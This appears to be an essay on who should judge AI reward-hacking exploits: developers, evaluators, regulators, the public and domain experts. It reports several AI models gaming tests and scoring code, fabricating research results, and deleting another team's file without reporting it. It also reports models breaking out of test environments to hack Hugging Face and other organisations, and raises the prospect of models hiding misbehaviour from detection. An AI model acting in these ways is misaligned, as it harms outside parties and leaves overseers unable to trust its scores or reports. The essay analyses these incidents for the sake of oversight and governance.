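In ordinary work, the user who asked for the work can find it hard to judge an exploit, because a user usually sees the result and not how the system got it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The user got the space and might well have been satisfied. Nobody asked the other team, which would have judged the deletion differently.

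### The developer and its score

Only the developer sees every attempt, so it has to make most of the decisions. But it also has a conflict of interest, because counting an exploit as a success raises the score it can report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has shown how much this can raise the score.

In June 2025, METR published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which described increasingly clear attempts by models to cheat on its tasks. METR found hacking in almost every attempt at one task, which was to speed up a training script without changing the resulting model. The US standards agency NIST quotes METR's observation that models often raised their scores by "modifying the tests or scoring code". NIST itself advises that scoring must capture what the evaluator intended and resist gaming.

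METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a model's ability as a *time horizon*. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR estimates it using more than a hundred software tasks of different lengths.

How an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change this number. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take experts 16 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds 30% of the time, so its horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer. If the evaluator discards the four cheating attempts, the rate is 50% and the horizon is 16 hours.

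METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. It defines cheating as raising performance by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In June 2026, in its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, METR (2026) reported that this OpenAI model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. It published the result under all three ways of counting:

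| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The most generous figure is at least 24 times the strictest. The choice of figure also changes how the model ranks against its competitors. The Decoder notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours in an earlier evaluation, which puts Sol either slightly behind it or far ahead. But only five of the 228 tasks in METR's test suite were that long, so any estimate in this range is shaky.

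METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The strict count probably understates what Sol can do, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had been unable to cheat. The generous count credits it with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. It could also inflate the score of a model that cheats mainly when it is stuck, because it removes attempts that would otherwise have failed.

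A long time horizon is good advertising, but it can also suggest that a model is nearing a level of capability at which its developer has promised stricter safeguards. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, has a "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR judged that Sol had not reached it, basing this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities rather than on its own three time horizons. A developer free to choose the scoring rule afterwards could count cheating as success in its advertisements and as failure in its risk assessment. Publishing the result under each rule, as METR did, makes this much harder.

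*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published in November, reported that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Longer tasks would help with the shortage at the top of the range, but somebody would still have to decide what to do with an attempt that cheats.

### How independent an evaluator is

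OpenAI was fairly open about Sol. It gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning and told METR about incidents inside the company. It also acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its report on the model, as R&D World notes.

But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

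Outside evaluators also have trouble interpreting a drop in observed misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was overt enough for OpenAI to detect and report. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to evade detection. Telling whether a model behaved better or only hid its misbehaviour would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

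That warning applies to recent results. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a reward-hacking test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of its runs, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. These results are good evidence of a difference in detected behaviour, and probably of real progress, since a gap this large would be hard to explain by concealment alone, but they can't show how much cheating the test missed.

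### When the cost falls on outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including Sol, had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Next Web reported that they did this to steal the hidden answers to their own evaluation. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

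No report suggests that either company permitted the attacks, so these were not cultivated exploits. They are still relevant to who should decide, because they harmed organisations that had no part in designing the tests. OpenAI can decide how to score a model that steals the answers from OpenAI's own computer, but it can't agree to a break-in on behalf of Hugging Face.

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator some say in such cases. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the large-scale risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that a company can be fined just for withholding information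 the AI Office requests, misleading the office or obstructing its tests of a model.

*EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and then asked both for more. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. A company that has broken the rules could be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

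The Act may not apply. It exempts research activities, and both incidents happened during testing, so legal experts have questioned whether the Commission has authority over them. But people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The purpose of a research exemption seems to favour the Commission. Researchers need freedom to run experiments that fail, and this freedom is easiest to justify when a failure harms only people who agreed to take part, which Hugging Face had not. But companies run these tests partly to discover dangerous behaviour before release. If disclosing an accident leads to a heavy fine, a company may test less or disclose less of what it finds. A regulator could reduce this problem by punishing poor containment but being more lenient with companies that disclose accidents promptly.

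Even if the Commission has the authority, it is too slow to rule on individual exploits. About five months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the report of a possible formal investigation. The Commission also works under political pressure. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google under a different law.

### Asking the public

Dharna and colleagues argue that people should have a democratic say in how AI behaves. Better supervision can make a system follow somebody's preferences, but it doesn't determine whose preferences those should be. They suggest consulting affected people periodically, through votes or other forms of participation, and updating models accordingly, because laws, attitudes and AI capabilities change.

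Dharna and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Koster and colleagues as one way to do this. The researchers collected data on people's behavior and preferences, trained AI agents to propose rules for a group, and had people vote on the outcomes. Dharna's team acknowledges that such methods still need work, especially when preferences conflict or a majority might override a minority's interests.

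The case for participation is strongest where an exploit burdens many people. No expert in scheduling software can say how much longer some patients should wait so that others can be seen sooner. That depends on what people consider fair, and the patients have at least as good a claim to decide it as the programmer.

The obvious objection to voting is that it is far too slow. Reflection's training run for Beam produced more than 100 million rollouts in four weeks, or about 40 a second. If one in a thousand had contained a doubtful exploit, someone would have had to rule on about 3,600 a day. Most voters would also not know whether a particular coil can bear a particular strain. Dharna and colleagues themselves say that manual inspection cannot keep up with the number and variety of exploits that capable models may find, and that oversight may need automated defences.

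This is a good objection to voting on individual exploits, but not to voting on general limits. People could decide, for instance, whether a hospital's software may ever delay one patient's care to improve an average, and a developer could then apply that decision to thousands of cases. But if developers train an AI to propose rules that win votes, votes become a proxy for good rules, and the AI could learn to propose rules that sound better than they are. Letting people vote after they have lived with the results, as in the experiment, should help.

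### Dividing the work

No single candidate can do the whole job, so it has to be divided among different people. Four procedures look useful, but some exist today much more fully than others.

Developers and evaluators can set some rules in advance, as with METR's rule on cheating and the categories on Trackmania leaderboards. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Tech Policy Press lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among its signatories, while Meta has not signed.

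A rule made early is harder to bend in favour of a particular result, but nobody can list unforeseen exploits, so it is better to write rules about effects than about specific exploits. A developer might refuse to reward any attempt that alters the scoring, uses the property of people outside the test, or puts unusual strain on equipment without its owner's consent. These three rules would cover FunSearch's altered answer, the attack on Hugging Face and the tokamak coils, although the third would work only if somebody measured the strain.

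A log of tolerated exploits would record what each exploit does, who approved it and why, whom it might harm, and when the decision is due for review. It would also record how often each exploit contributes to a reported score, so that anyone could calculate the score without it. No developer appears to publish such a log. The nearest equivalents are the reports that companies issue with new models, where they mention some cheating, and a public repository where Dharna and colleagues collect anecdotes, but neither records what a developer has decided to allow. Since a detailed list would help people who want to use the loopholes, the developer could publish the totals and show the full entries only to an auditor.

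Outside audits exist, but on the developer's terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, so an auditor can evidently disagree in public with a company that gives it access.

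However, readers can't fully check that disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was able to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These audits also dealt with the pace and risks of AI research, whereas an auditor of exploits would need to sample individual rulings, including those where the developer decided that nothing was wrong.

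Appeals to domain experts happen informally. The tokamak physicists could object because they worked beside the developers and controlled the machine, and the drivers who tested GT Sophy had similar influence because they were invited. People affected by other systems usually have no such influence. A formal appeal would let an equipment owner or an outside expert suspend an exploit until someone other than the developer had reviewed it.

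Experts could handle this only if they ruled on types of exploit rather than on each attempt. Training tends to repeat whatever works, so the 100,000 doubtful attempts in the Beam example might come from just 200 different exploits. If rules set in advance settled 180 of those, the experts would have 20 left to consider in four weeks. An automated judge could sort the attempts by type, but people should check a sample because such judges make mistakes.

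The developer can save the disputed attempts and leave them out of training until the experts have decided. Rewarding the attempts in the meantime would make the exploit more common, and giving them zero reward would teach the model to avoid what might turn out to be a discovery.
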